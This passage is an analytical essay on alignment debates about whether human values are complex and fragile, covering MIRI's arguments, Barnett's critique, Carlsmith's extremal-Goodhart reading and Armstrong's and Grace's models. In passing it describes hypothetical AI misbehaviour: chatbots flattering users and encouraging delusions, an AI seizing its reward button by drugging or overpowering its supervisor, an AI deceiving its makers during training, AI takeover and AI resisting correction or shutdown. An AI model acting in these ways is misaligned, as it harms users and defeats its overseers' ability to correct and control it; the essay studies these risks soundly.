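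A commenter on his post gave the example of an AI that likes making watery stuff and then learns that water can contain ordinary hydrogen or a heavier form of it. The AI might decide that it had only ever liked heavy water, or it might put nine tenths of its effort into heavy water and the rest into the ordinary kind. Its makers could have trained it for years without thinking of either outcome.

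Soares's test case was the "diamond maximiser", an imaginary AI that reliably makes as much diamond as it can. People had sent him training schemes that might make an AI care a little about diamonds in some contexts. He thought these schemes missed the point, because the AI's motivations would still be tangled and it might lose interest in diamonds on reflection.

A diamond maximiser has a simple goal, so the complexity of human values can't explain why it is hard to build. Soares agreed on this point with Yudkowsky's 2016 strawberry example. But an AI that nobody managed to aim would produce a bad future because its goals had nothing to do with people. The fragility thesis describes a different failure, in which an AI has nearly all the right values but is missing one. It therefore explains less of the problem if most of the difficulty lies in aiming.

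It is harder to tell whether Soares had always divided the problem this way. In a 2017 talk, he said the critical work was mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure the AI's search for actions was correctly connected to the result. He didn't say which task was larger, so the talk is compatible with his October 2023 estimate that "picking something worth optimizing for" was less than a fifth of the problem.

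### Predictions and preferences

Yudkowsky gave the fullest version of the proponents' account in October 2023, in a long comment under Barnett's post. He said that at no time since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would find it hard to predict something as simple as whether a person would give a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. Critics, in his view, thought the argument went straight from the complexity of wishes to the difficulty of predicting them. He said it had another step, and the whole argument runs roughly like this:

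1. Even a simple wish has a great many hidden conditions.
2. An AI that can safely grant the wish must have those conditions among its preferences, so what has to enter its preferences is complicated.
3. Getting something into an AI's preferences is a different task from getting it into its predictions, and nobody knows how to do it reliably. The more there is to get in, the harder and more dangerous the task becomes.
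4. An AI that predicts human judgements well has therefore made progress on the easier task, which is little reason for optimism about the harder one.

The first two steps are already in the 2007 essay. The argument depends mostly on the third. In the comment he mainly asserted it, tying it to Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". The earlier *AGI Ruin* gives a reason for it, claiming that the world corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals. The fourth step follows only if better prediction does little to make the third task easier.

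Yudkowsky defended the fourth step by comparing an AI's knowledge of human values to low-friction ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. He held that this knowledge was necessary and was always going to come. Similarly, the bearings would be useful and might even be part of the machine, if anyone could build one. Engineers also know how to keep improving them. But friction in the bearings was never the main obstacle, so better bearings should not make anyone much more hopeful about the machine.

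The analogy is stronger than Yudkowsky's stated view. A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of physics, whereas he wrote in *AGI Ruin* that alignment is possible even in practice, given enough time and unlimited retries. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. The analogy also assumes that progress on knowledge leaves the rest of the problem as hard as before, which is disputed. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, for example, Carlsmith thinks an AI that acquires human-like concepts early is more likely to have motivations built out of them.

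Yudkowsky acknowledged that some of his wording was new, referring to the divide "between prediction and preference (as I would now term it)". He wished someone had archived his old conversations so he could show how often he had drawn this distinction. He also admitted that MIRI had not expected anything like GPT-4. He thought it was easier to foresee what a finished superintelligence will be able to do than the stages on the way there. The older essays didn't repeat at every point that a superintelligence would be good at predicting what people say, because nobody writing them expected a much weaker system to do it first.

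His colleagues made similar admissions, which Barnett quoted. Bensinger said he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach GPT-4's command of language before matching people at science in general, and that this had changed some of their models of AI. Soares agreed that one possible support for the pessimistic argument, that an AI would develop with hardly any exposure to humanity, did not hold for language models, but he did not particularly recall anyone relying on it. He remembered people saying that of course the AI could read Wikipedia and work out what humans value, but "the hard bit is in making it care".

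The texts from before 2017 partly support that memory. Bensinger expected a finished superintelligence to understand human values, but his 2013 argument about an ignorant seed AI comes close to the supporting argument that Soares gave up. So the proponents have been consistent about what a finished superintelligence would understand, but they were wrong about how AI would develop on the way there. That development matters to their argument because it determines whether people can work with a machine that understands them before it becomes too powerful to retrain.

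Yudkowsky's strongest historical claim in the comment is that MIRI was "always in every instance" talking about getting human values into an AI's preferences, never into its predictions. This is hard to reconcile with Bensinger's 2013 list of ways a seed AI might fail to understand language. The claim also divides the subject into preferences and predictions, and neither category obviously includes a usable description of values that people could consult themselves. Barnett had written about such a description, and he replied that he had never accused MIRI of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people.

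Another participant tried to summarize both positions, and Barnett accepted the summary of his own. It said that GPT-4 had made the necessary message very short, since a programmer could now write code that asks GPT-4 what is good. A defender of MIRI's position answered that a programmer could just as briefly write "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good". Nobody thinks this solves part of the alignment problem, because the AI still has no reason to act on the answer. The comparison is somewhat unfair to GPT-4, which, unlike the stranger, might be part of the system that developers are training. But it does show that a short instruction is not enough if nothing makes the AI follow it.

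### 13,333 bits

Yudkowsky returned to the Outcome Pump twice in 2024. In May he added a note at the head of the 2007 essay, complaining that people were misrepresenting it as proof that MIRI had expected machines to have trouble understanding human values. He pointed out that the device in the story is not an AI, and argued that he would have used an AI as the main example if he had meant to write about what AIs can't do. He said the essay was about the algorithmic complexity of human values, which matters because it is the complexity of what someone would have to get an AI to want.

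In a longer comment the same year, Yudkowsky tried to quantify the parable's claim in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. He wrote that a device with enormous power would need perhaps a few tens of thousands of bits in its "steering function", the part that selects outcomes, to reliably give people what they wanted. He used 13,333 as a stand-in and said that anything between a hundred bits and a billion would be about the same problem. As ordinary text, 13,333 bits is about 1,700 characters, less than a page, and a billion bits is 125 megabytes.

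He then made a concession missing from the earlier restatements, that the parable is not a claim that getting these bits into the steering function is particularly difficult. As far as the parable goes, people might be able to do it by typing in 13,333 yes-or-no answers. The parable is about how much has to go in, and any claim that putting it there is hard needs separate arguments.

A calculation shows why the amount would matter if those other arguments are right. If each answer has a 99.9% chance of arriving intact, independently of the rest, the chance that all 13,333 do is about one in 600,000. The calculation assumes that every answer is essential, which is an extreme form of fragility. It also assumes that the errors are independent, which would be wrong if an AI could acquire the whole set at once by coming to care about something it already represents.

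The 2007 text supports this reading in part. Yudkowsky wrote there that a finite message could describe all the judgements a person would make, and that finite does not mean small. The bits are a new way of putting the same idea. But he also wrote that a wish with ever more exclusions was turning into "a giant lookup table", and he feared that the Open-Source Wish Project, a real attempt to word wishes so that nothing could go wrong, was futile. Those remarks are about how hard it is to say what one wants, at least by listing cases. One can reconcile them with the 2024 comment by supposing that the 13,333 answers identify a compact rule from which all the separate judgements follow, though someone would still have to know which questions to ask.

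One reviewer of Barnett's post called it implausible that the essay is not about AI. Yudkowsky had opened the essay by sorting genies into kinds, including those that "aren't very powerful or intelligent", and went on to imagine what a more intelligent genie might do, so it is natural to read the genie as an AI. His choice of a mindless pump does count against the cruder accusation, because a device that understands nothing can't illustrate a failure of understanding. But the parable is no evidence for the restated thesis either, because the pump never knows what its user wants and so isn't an example of knowing without caring. Yudkowsky accepted this, writing that he had tried elsewhere to cover the distinction between knowing and caring.

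He said less about the question that had started the argument. He granted that language models can answer questions about how one would want the rescue to go, and that developers can get them to use this knowledge when they predict text. He denied that either fact was very hopeful, but said that explaining why would take a separate post. Several readers objected that models trained to follow instructions do more than predict, since they mostly carry out requests as people mean them. In his comment, he defended what he meant in 2007 and left this objection largely unanswered.

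### An AI that cares a little

Yudkowsky and Soares put their case to a general audience in September 2025 with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A month later, in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares divided the problem in two. The first part is choosing a direction that people wouldn't regret however hard an AI pursued it. The second is that developers point the AI one way and it goes a slightly different way. Soares thought the second was the more pressing problem with current AI.

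Soares's example was chatbots that encourage the delusions of users with psychosis. He said that any of these systems, if asked whether to tell such a user to get some sleep or that he is the chosen one, will recommend sleep. In practice, some have encouraged the delusions although their makers had asked them to stop. This looks like a real case of knowing without caring, but it could also be a failure of understanding, because a model might answer the direct question correctly and still fail to notice the same symptoms in the middle of a conversation.

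Greenberg suggested that the chatbots might be pleasing users because their training had rewarded it. Soares conceded that the line was blurry. If developers reward a model whenever a user gives a thumbs-up, and none of those users is vulnerable to psychosis, the data fit "flatter people as much as possible" about as well as they fit "help people". Because developers use the thumbs-up both to describe what they want and to instill it, they can't always tell, when something goes wrong, whether they described the wrong thing or failed to instill the right one. Soares still thought that the cases together showed models acquiring shallow drives that only resemble what their makers were training for.

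He and Yudkowsky addressed fragility itself in the book's online supplement, on a page called *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*. They answer that an AI might, but "not in the way that matters". They argue that behaving well 95% of the time doesn't make an AI 95% good, and that nobody should expect such an AI to set aside a decent share of the universe for people.

Yudkowsky and Soares reuse the 2009 essay's example of a mind without boredom, but this time they add that they don't consider it a plausible outcome. They reason that engineers skilled enough to give an AI every good value except novelty would almost certainly be skilled enough to stop it from acting on its own before they had finished.

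This is clearly a change in how they use the example. In 2009 Yudkowsky neither called it a forecast nor said that it was an unlikely way to fail. The supplement keeps the principle that a near miss can be catastrophic but predicts that the real miss will be much wider, so the people who use this example, the most famous illustration of fragility, don't expect anyone to face the situation it describes.

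The supplement's main argument distinguishes two things that "partly human" values could mean. Let H stand for everything people value, rightly understood, and X for whatever else an AI wants. An AI that maximises X + H/1,000,000 has full human values at a very low weight. If it eventually has nearly as much of X as it can use, the small term starts to matter, and people may get a modest world of their own that is good by their standards. An AI with partial human values has, in place of H, some other quantity with pieces missing or altered, and giving that quantity more weight doesn't restore those pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people who hope for a small share of the future imagine the first kind of AI, but that training is far more likely to produce the second.

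Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that an AI does pick up a slight preference for "free people getting what they want" and devotes a billionth of the universe to it. They doubt this would happen, but ask what the phrase might mean to such an AI. It could grant every wish without safeguards, so that humanity ends the first time someone wishes for it to end. It could satisfy people's spite as faithfully as their love, or hold them forever to the moral opinions of the 2020s. If it counted nearly all animals as people, it might build a paradise for nematode worms, which are the most numerous. These cases illustrate how many readings of a kindly phrase have nothing to do with what people mean by it, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that they are not predictions.

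They also expect an AI's preferences to interfere with one another. People who want to conserve nature might still get rid of the parasites that eat their way out of living animals, if they could. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise want to change it first. Soares told Greenberg that people once cared a little about wolves and bred them into dogs.

This makes the same claim as the fragility thesis of 2009, but addresses readers who hope that a small amount of kindness will be enough. It also brings back some of what *AGI Ruin* had set aside. Keeping a few happy humans in a terrarium would meet the demand for survivors, but the online supplement calls the loss of everything else a tragedy on a cosmic scale. Yudkowsky and Soares don't base their argument on this, because they think even the terrarium is unlikely.

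Yudkowsky and Soares make their most important qualification in a footnote, where they write that they are not demanding perfect values. Loading all of humanity's preferences into an AI, they say, can be no harder than giving it a goal that "points at" humans and at what humans are trying to do, or would be if they were wiser and knew more. Nobody has to identify and weight every human desire, a task they call "a ridiculously doomed endeavor".

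Extrapolated volition was already a way of referring to human values without listing them, and Barnett quotes an Arbital passage whose writer thought it plausible that an indirect definition would be much shorter than a direct one. The footnote is more explicit about how this affects the rest of the argument. If pointing works, the number of separate human preferences is no longer a separate difficulty. The 13,333 bits can stay in the AI's knowledge of people, and only the much shorter pointer has to be in its preferences. The second step of the 2023 argument, from complicated wishes to complicated preferences, then holds only for an AI whose goal has to contain the whole content of human values.

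Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this makes the problem easy. Pointing avoids the difficulty of having too many preferences to list, but they think it avoids no other difficulty. An AI would still need the right notion of "humanity" and of what people are trying to do, and would have to pursue both in the right way. They call the whole idea a pipe dream as long as developers are rushing to grow AIs that nobody understands. They also think it's more important that an AI lets people change it when they discover a mistake, even if the change alters everything it would go on to do.

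## The critics' account: one of two difficulties was dropped

Matthew Barnett accepted much of the proponents' account. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he granted that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had never expected AIs to have trouble understanding human values, and that they had always thought making an AI care about those values would take something more. He put a note at the top asking readers not to think he had said otherwise, but many still did.

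His complaint was narrower. He thought MIRI's writers had once considered two things hard: producing a usable description of human values, and getting an AI to care about those values. In his view, GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in March 2023, had made the first look much easier, but the proponents answered as though only the second had ever been hard.

### Two ways for an instruction to fail

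Someone can fail to carry out an instruction because it leaves out part of what the speaker meant, or because they don't want to follow it. Barnett thought nearly all the older evidence he could find showed MIRI worrying about both. His main example of the incomplete instruction is a 2017 talk by Soares. Soares retold the scene from Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room, which he called pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. The first difficulty he named was that Mickey's objective left out other things Mickey cares about. The broom pursues exactly the objective it has, so it isn't disobeying him.

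Soares also wrote in 2016 that "Safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be no easy task." This supports Barnett's account better than the broom example does, because Soares assumes that the machine already has a good model of a person and still expects difficulty in extracting that person's preferences in a usable form.

Barnett's other long quotation, from MIRI's 2017 technical agenda, supports both sides. The agenda compared learning human intentions to recognising cats in pictures. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out cats, but a program can learn to recognise them from examples, and according to the agenda a program would have to learn its operators' intentions in the same way. The agenda also pointed out that people who discover what natural selection "intended" sex for do not give up contraception. Likewise, an AI clever enough to work out its makers' goals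 would pursue them only if its makers built it to do so. The agenda is therefore good evidence that in 2017 MIRI saw this second problem as well as the problem of description.

Barnett used "description" to mean an explicit function that people can consult and that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. He thought GPT-4 was on its way to being one, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a reasonable written verdict, and it usually does what people intend instead of what they literally say. He expected developers would soon be able to ask such questions of models that also handle images, and use the answers as an adequate "human value function". He offered to bet against anyone at MIRI who doubted that AIs would soon tell good outcomes from bad about as reliably as people do.

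He took the ordinary person as his standard because Yudkowsky had written in 2007 about the judgements "you would make", and those are presumably already in the reader's head. Soares replied that even ordinary people can't directly single out what is worth optimising for in a form fit for a superintelligent optimiser, though he accepted that sufficiently careful people could do it indirectly.

Barnett had made the same argument more briefly in a comment in April 2023, where he asked why MIRI had made such a fuss about the complexity of value if nobody had predicted that identifying values would be hard. One reader answered that an AI's understanding of human values might consist of 4,000 unlabelled nodes in a network of a trillion, which would be no help unless someone could find those nodes and connect them to the AI's motivation. Barnett replied that he was only proposing to ask the network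 questions, not to search it for anything.

The same reader doubted that GPT-4's judgement would extend to designing a technological utopia. Barnett considered this moving the goalposts, since hardly any human could design one either. He argued that an AI that followed common-sense morality would not need to, because common sense forbids doing anything drastic and irreversible straight away, and that it would instead work out with people what future they wanted. This is a reasonable answer to the demand for a finished plan, but it assumes that the AI follows common-sense morality and doesn't merely describe it, so it depends on solving the problem that Barnett had set aside.

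When a reader called Linch summarised the post in terms of the complexity and fragility of values, Barnett agreed but said he was making no claim about fragility. He wrote that an AI could still be a catastrophe if it had every human value except that it thought murder was fine. He objected to using the complexity of human values as a reason to expect that an AI would lack some of them.

Barnett later said the important thing was having an explicit, easily obtained representation of human values that developers could use in training. He did not mean that values had turned out to be simple. Another reader pointed out that GPT-4 could hardly show that they were, because Yudkowsky had traced human values to the human genome, and the reader estimated that GPT-4 is about a thousand times larger than the genome. A model that size could represent human values well even if they were as complicated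 as Yudkowsky supposed.

### The genie that cares too exactly

Proponents often sum up their position with the phrase "the genie knows, but doesn't care", from Bensinger's 2013 reply to Loosemore. They use it to mean that an AI could understand what people want and have no interest in providing it. Barnett argued that Bensinger was describing something else. The genie in the essay cares about the utility function its programmers wrote, and maximises it exactly, but doesn't care what they meant by it.

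Much of the essay supports him. Bensinger asked why a superintelligence should stay stuck with the crude goal it started with, and answered that the programmers' "imperfect understanding remains the causal basis" of whatever it does later. He imagined an AI that can simulate its programmers accurately enough to know they would wish they had written different code, but that still turns a cluster of galaxies into paperclips. Throughout the example, the code succeeds in giving the AI the goal written in it.

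But in the essay's opening, a man summons a superintelligence, wishes aloud for his values to be fulfilled, and ends up in a heap of ashes. Bensinger commented that a real wish machine might ignore spoken commands, and that if it didn't, its own values would determine how it responded. This genie hears and understands a request but feels free to ignore it, much as the proponents say. Barnett's reading is right about the code but wrong, or at least incomplete, about the spoken wish.

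The two are compatible, because the genie's code is what makes it ignore the wish. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* had explained Yudkowsky's view this way. In the commenter's example, an AI with the goal of making humans happy puts everyone on a dopamine drip. It listens to their protests, believes them, and understands that its programmers now regard the goal as a mistake, but it carries on because nobody programmed it to want what its programmers want.

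Neither text describes the failure that proponents stressed from 2022 onwards, in which developers reward the right behaviour but training produces an AI with some other goal. One of Barnett's readers concluded from this that, if Barnett was right about the essay, its argument assumes a hand-written utility function and doesn't apply to language models, which have none. That seems correct for that particular mechanism. But the general point, that knowing what someone wants doesn't give an AI a motive to provide it, doesn't depend on how the AI got its goals.

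### What MIRI's defenders replied

Barnett thought Yudkowsky's long reply about predictions and preferences was meant for someone else. His best guess was that Yudkowsky was answering "a stock character" made up of everyone who had given him a cruder version of the argument over the years. Barnett said he sympathised, but complained that Soares and Bensinger had misread him in the same way, and that readers had upvoted all three.

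The critic was partly to blame for the misreading. He added the paragraph that most plainly separates a usable function from mere understanding after the others had replied, and the version they saw made the point less prominently. A year later he admitted that he had been careless with his language. One participant who had first misread him thought that Yudkowsky's argument holds even when the misreading is corrected, because somebody still has to get a powerful AI to care about the answers of a machine that answers every ethical question well.

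Bensinger went through Barnett's quotations one at a time. He noted that the Arbital page defining value identification was a three-sentence stub that didn't make clear whether the outcomes had to be pinpointed in the AI's beliefs or in its goals. He searched MIRI's website for the term and found nothing. After Barnett explained that he meant a function people could consult, Bensinger said he saw how this differed from being good at language, but that MIRI had never considered it an important part of the problem.

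Barnett answered with another Arbital page, which he assumed Yudkowsky had written. Its writer imagined a function that takes a complete physical description of the universe and returns its true value, and wrote that "this probably solves the whole problem". This is the best evidence in the exchange that someone at MIRI thought an explicit value function would be very valuable. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4, which takes a few sentences of English instead of the state of the universe and gives roughly an ordinary person's verdict. Barnett acknowledged that the verdicts differ but thought the problem was otherwise the same.

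Another participant, Lauro Langosco, put the historical objection most directly, saying he could find no text in which anyone at MIRI claimed it would be hard to build an AI with GPT-4's understanding of human values and GPT-4's willingness to answer honestly. Barnett replied that they didn't need to have made that exact claim, since they had said that specifying values would be hard. Langosco thought specification was still unsolved, and that Barnett's definition made it almost trivial and of little use for alignment.

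Bensinger also thought people were moving from "AI is good at language" to "alignment is easy", which would follow only if MIRI had once believed that AI's poor grasp of language was a large part of why alignment looked hard. If anyone there had believed this, he wrote, it should be easy to find Yudkowsky or Soares saying so at some point in 20 years. He noted that MIRI had made a point of denying it in its 2014 research agenda. The Outcome Pump is bad at language, but he didn't think the argument relied on this, because a pump connected to a good conversationalist would still need the right content in its goals. This is a fair reply to the inference he described, but another reader pointed out that Barnett hadn't made that inference.

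Bensinger also asked what an AI that merely matched people's moral reasoning would add, since the world already has people who can reason about morality. Barnett said he was only arguing that the task had proved easier than MIRI expected, whether or not that helped. Another commenter gave a better answer, pointing out that a language model works much faster than a person and doesn't tire. It could judge far more cases than any human adviser, and so give an AI in training far more information about human values.

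When the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo pressed him for a concrete plan, Barnett broadly endorsed one in which developers would ask a model whether outcomes were good or bad and use its answers as rewards to train a more capable agent. He thought the general strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction, at least for AIs of about human ability, but only if someone first found a way to make the agent adopt the goal the rewards were meant to teach. Kokotajlo thought that condition sounded like basically the whole alignment problem.

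### What a value function would simplify

When the exchange resumed in 2024 under Yudkowsky's new note on the Outcome Pump, it turned to why a good description might make an AI easier to align. Barnett asked readers to imagine a transparent function that reliably scores any state of the world. Programmers could connect this function directly to an AI, however complex the function is, and the AI would then only have to care about the function's output rather than come to care about something very complicated.

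Yudkowsky replied that nobody can connect a function to an AI directly, because the function has to exist as some physical thing, such as a person pressing a button. An AI that experimented to find out what controlled the button would discover that it could get the button pressed by drugging the person or by building a robot to seize the button. Barnett was more hopeful that the supervisor would stay in control. He argued that checking an answer is usually easier than producing one, and that developers can use tools with no goals of their own to help them check.

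Barnett and Yudkowsky also disagreed about vocabulary. Barnett called the 2007 parable a clear case of an "outer alignment" problem, a term researchers introduced in 2019 for choosing the right objective. They paired it with "inner alignment", which means getting a trained system to pursue that objective. Yudkowsky rejected this as an anachronism and said he had never seen the two as cleanly separate. A problem can exist before it has a name, but Barnett's argument depends on some division between describing values and instilling them. If the two can't be separated, progress on describing values doesn't leave developers with half the work done.

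A third participant distinguished two reasons why complicated values might be hard to instil in an AI. The first is that they might be harder to specify, in which case a good model of them is a real advance. The second is that AIs might get their goals from a process that nobody can steer and that favours simple goals, so complicated human values would be unlikely to arise by chance. Being able to question GPT-4 does not address this second difficulty.

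Someone else then pointed out that the argument about chance barely depends on complexity. If a goal takes N bits to specify, a random string of that length has a 1 in 2^N chance of being the right one, so even a 30-bit goal would come up only about once in a billion tries. An unsteered process would therefore miss human values even if they were very simple. Complexity is decisive only when developers have enough control to secure a simple goal but not a complicated one. In either case, the outcome depends on how well developers can steer, which is also where Soares had placed most of the difficulty.

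### Understanding arrived early

Another criticism applies whether or not MIRI ever thought values were hard to describe. In the discussion of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a commenter called gallabytes pointed out that the dispute is about what AIs understand before they become superintelligent, since nobody disputes what a superintelligence would understand. According to gallabytes, Yudkowsky had expected AIs to grasp human concepts only after they became superintelligent, or very slightly before, and this had turned out to be wrong. Barnett suspected the same thing, and suggested in a footnote that MIRI had found objectives so hard to specify partly because it expected AIs to learn language too late to help.

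Martin Randall, another reader, focused on what people could safely use. In 2007 everyone could agree that a superintelligence would be able to extract human values and put them in a convenient form, but consulting one that didn't share those values would be fatal. By 2023 people had a tool that did a decent job, and they had consulted it a great deal without dying. Randall thought this was a real but modest change of view for everyone, not only for MIRI. The new evidence bears on part of item 24 in Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43, and Randall thought the rest of the list would still be more than enough to kill everyone.

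In the older picture, programmers fixed the AI's goal before the AI understood people, so they could not use its understanding to set the goal. One commenter argued that if developers can instead build an AI from parts that already contain human concepts, they may be able to use those concepts when they set the goal. The commenter admitted that this is hard with networks that people can barely interpret or steer.

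As evidence of what Yudkowsky had expected, Barnett cites Yudkowsky's 2010 reply to the LessWrong contributor who thought controlling the Earth was only modestly harder than understanding English. Yudkowsky answered "Well said" and hoped to remember the line. Bensinger was exasperated to see this exchange used against them. He objected that a wrong forecast about language doesn't show that Yudkowsky thought language would solve a major part of alignment.

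The remark is also less striking in context. The contributor was comparing AI with chess, where computers took a few decades to get from making legal moves to beating grandmasters, and doubted that the step from English to controlling the Earth would take as long. That leaves room for a gap of some years, so one reader didn't think events had refuted the remark. It gives limited support to the claim about what Yudkowsky expected, but it isn't evidence about which part of alignment he found hard.

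Bensinger asked for specific ways in which AI's good language ability would leave humanity better placed if superintelligence were eight years away. Gallabytes suggested making AIs reason in text that people can read, and thought this would often work better than the alternatives because language can express so much. Gallabytes added that Bensinger should think about the problem for five minutes, by a clock, to find more ideas. Bensinger answered that MIRI had already tried to use language models in this way in its Visible Thoughts Project. He agreed that language models had opened some new research directions, but asked whether this idea and four more like it would solve a major part of the problem.

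Yudkowsky accepted that there was a gain but argued that a larger loss came with it. He wrote that AI's arrival through deep learning was "a huge update against alignment success" because deep learning is so opaque. Programmers can at least read a goal they have written into code, but whatever plays the part of a goal in a trained network is spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. He also saw "a small update in favor" in the possibility that language models would end up at the centre of powerful AI, since people might then manage to make readable sentences an essential part of its reasoning.

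One commenter retorted that networks are transparent, because developers can read and change every number in them. Another replied that access to the numbers isn't understanding, which is surely what Yudkowsky had meant. A better objection is that the size of Yudkowsky's loss depends on what he had expected. Deep learning was very bad news for someone who once hoped to build AI from parts that people understood. Someone who never expected such a design has no loss to weigh against the gain, and can reasonably count language models as good news. Both could still agree about how dangerous the situation is now.

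Yudkowsky added that a model of how people talk about morality is the wrong thing to put in charge of the galaxy. He would want an AI to prefer having a low impact, for example, or accepting correction. He thought these preferences were missing from the training data because humans don't have them. A reader answered that the ideas must be in the data, since people write about them, and that accepting correction is mostly an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". A model could therefore learn the concepts, but it might not acquire the preferences, because it is trained mostly on the writings of people who don't want to be switched off.

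### Arguments about the past and arguments about AI

Barnett made historical claims about what MIRI once thought, what the genie stood for and when Yudkowsky expected AI to acquire language. Even if all of them are right, that would not make the next AI any safer. Barnett himself wrote at the end of the post that MIRI's current arguments matter far more than any mistakes it made ten years earlier. One reader disagreed, arguing that people who have repeatedly been wrong in the same direction deserve less attention for what they say now.

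The history is also harder to settle than either side acknowledged. MIRI's older texts rarely distinguished describing values from instilling them, so a sentence about the difficulty of specifying values can refer to either or both. Barnett's claim that MIRI treated specification as hard and important is well supported, but his assumption that its writers meant something GPT-4's answers could provide is less so.

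The disagreements about AI itself don't depend on what the old essays said. They concern whether a model that people can question makes it easier to instil values in a more powerful system, and whether its judgements are good enough for that purpose. Vojta Kovařík, who sided with MIRI on the history, was willing to say that current language models do care about people's preferences. He thought the problem had always been getting powerful AIs to care robustly, with no competing goals, in new situations, and under much more optimisation pressure than anyone has yet applied. He said he would change his mind if users couldn't trick a language model into breaking its rules, even without separate filters on its inputs and outputs.

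## The narrower reading: fragility matters only under extreme optimisation

Kovařík's worry about optimisation pressure leads to a third reading of the thesis, which Carlsmith has set out most fully. On this reading, slightly wrong values could ruin the future if something pursued them hard enough, but people may not need to build an AI that pursues its values that hard.

Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, defined value fragility as the claim that "slightly-different value systems tend to lead in importantly-different directions" under extreme optimisation. He thought Yudkowsky's 2009 essay left it unclear whether the optimisation had to be extreme. It doesn't have to be in the case of paperclips, since even a half-hearted paperclip maker produces almost nothing that people value, and people going about their own business make few paperclips. But a paperclip maker's values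 are much more than slightly different from human values. Carlsmith suggested instead imagining an AI that tries to be helpful, harmless and honest but has slightly odd versions of those ideas. It would behave much as its makers intended in ordinary situations, and it is far less obvious how hard it would have to pursue its odd ideas before the results became unrecognisable.

### Why a hard search magnifies small errors

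People often judge something they care about by a simpler measure. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives the example of test scores, which stand in for education. Scores and learning usually rise together, but a school that cares only about scores can raise them without teaching students anything. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it their target.

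In an earlier essay, *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith wrote that the closest thing he had seen to a formal argument for fragility was a version of this law called extremal Goodhart. A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one on a limited range of outcomes. A powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where the two functions may be unrelated. If so, the outcome that scores highest on the wrong function is no better, by the right one, than an outcome picked at random, and a random arrangement of matter is worth almost nothing to people.

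An invented example shows why the size of the search matters. Suppose a program scores plans whose true values follow a bell curve around zero, nearly all between −3 and 3. The scores are exact except on one plan in a million, where a fault adds a random bonus of up to 10,000 points. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of ten plans will almost certainly avoid the fault and get a plan worth about 1.5. Among a billion plans, about a thousand will have faulty scores. Someone who picks the highest-scoring of these billion will get a plan with an enormous bonus and a true value close to zero, even though the search included a plan worth about 6.

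The result depends on how common large errors are. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* considers a case in which errors also follow a bell curve. Extreme results are then so rare that fewer than one in a hundred of those at least four standard deviations above average reach five. If value and error are equally variable, a score of 10 is much more likely to consist of about 5 points of each than of 10 points of error and no value. Searching harder still improves the true result in this case, though by less than the score rises.

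Extreme optimisation is therefore disastrous only if some errors are large and common enough to dominate the top of the ranking. Carlsmith acknowledged that the general argument was not airtight, because it still needs an explanation of when and why the two utility functions diverge. In an appendix to his 2025 essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he wrote that he had not yet seen the theory worked out rigorously.

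### How wrong is slightly wrong?

Carlsmith's definition also leaves open what counts as a slight difference. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of putting a minus sign in front of a utility function. This is about the smallest change anyone could make to the function's text, but it makes an optimiser pursue the worst possible outcome, whereas most small changes do far less damage.

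In *On the fragility of values*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong used a toy model to separate harmful errors from harmless ones. The right utility function, U, is the lowest of a hundred quantities such as friendship, love and autonomy, so a world scores well only if it has plenty of all of them. V is the same function with autonomy left out. An AI that maximises V has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so its world would probably score zero on U. A reader objected that a world can contain a lot of something nobody is maximising, as ours does with carbon dioxide. Armstrong replied that this is true of very few things.

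Now suppose the AI has the whole of U but adds to it an error W, which is always between 0 and 1. Call the best possible world a, and the world that the AI chooses b. Because the AI ranks b at least as high as a,

U(b) + W(b) ≥ U(a) + W(a), and so U(a) − U(b) ≤ W(b) − W(a) ≤ 1.

The AI therefore loses at most one unit of true value, no matter how hard it optimises. If a good future is worth thousands of units, this loss is negligible. Armstrong concluded that values are fragile while someone is defining them but fairly robust once a utility function contains them all.

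His proof requires the error to be small in every possible world, including those nobody has thought of. In the extremal Goodhart argument, the error is known to be small only in familiar worlds. The two are consistent, but they lead to opposite conclusions about a "slightly wrong" AI. Which one applies depends on the kind of error that methods of building AI produce.

Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, raised this question in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She noticed that in the standard examples of fragility, a person writes down what is valuable and forgets an item such as boredom or consciousness. She compared this to describing a face and forgetting to mention nostrils. A machine-learning system trained on many faces also learns an imperfect model of a face, but its output usually looks very much like one. Grace guessed that learned values, though still somewhat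 wrong, would preserve much more of what is valuable than written ones.

Some of Grace's readers doubted that the comparison would hold under optimisation. One suggested finding the image that a classifier rates as most cat-like and checking whether people see a cat. Another quoted researchers who had searched for images that most strongly excite parts of a network and had mostly found noise and nonsensical patterns. This is a problem for Grace's argument only if an AI would search for the world that best fits its idea of a good one, in the way that such a search looks for the most cat-like image. Another reader pointed out that an AI that deceives its makers during training might not be a near miss, because it would behave well whatever its goal was, and training would no longer keep that goal close to the intended one.

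Grace's other doubt was about speed. If an AI takes over the world suddenly, its mistakes become permanent. If AIs gain influence gradually, people can keep correcting them, and the outcome depends on whether the corrections keep pace. She noted that laws and social pressure already partly restrain many powerful things that don't share broad human values, including corporations and some individuals. She thought people had focused too much on whether an AI's values were perfect and too little on the relative size of these different effects.

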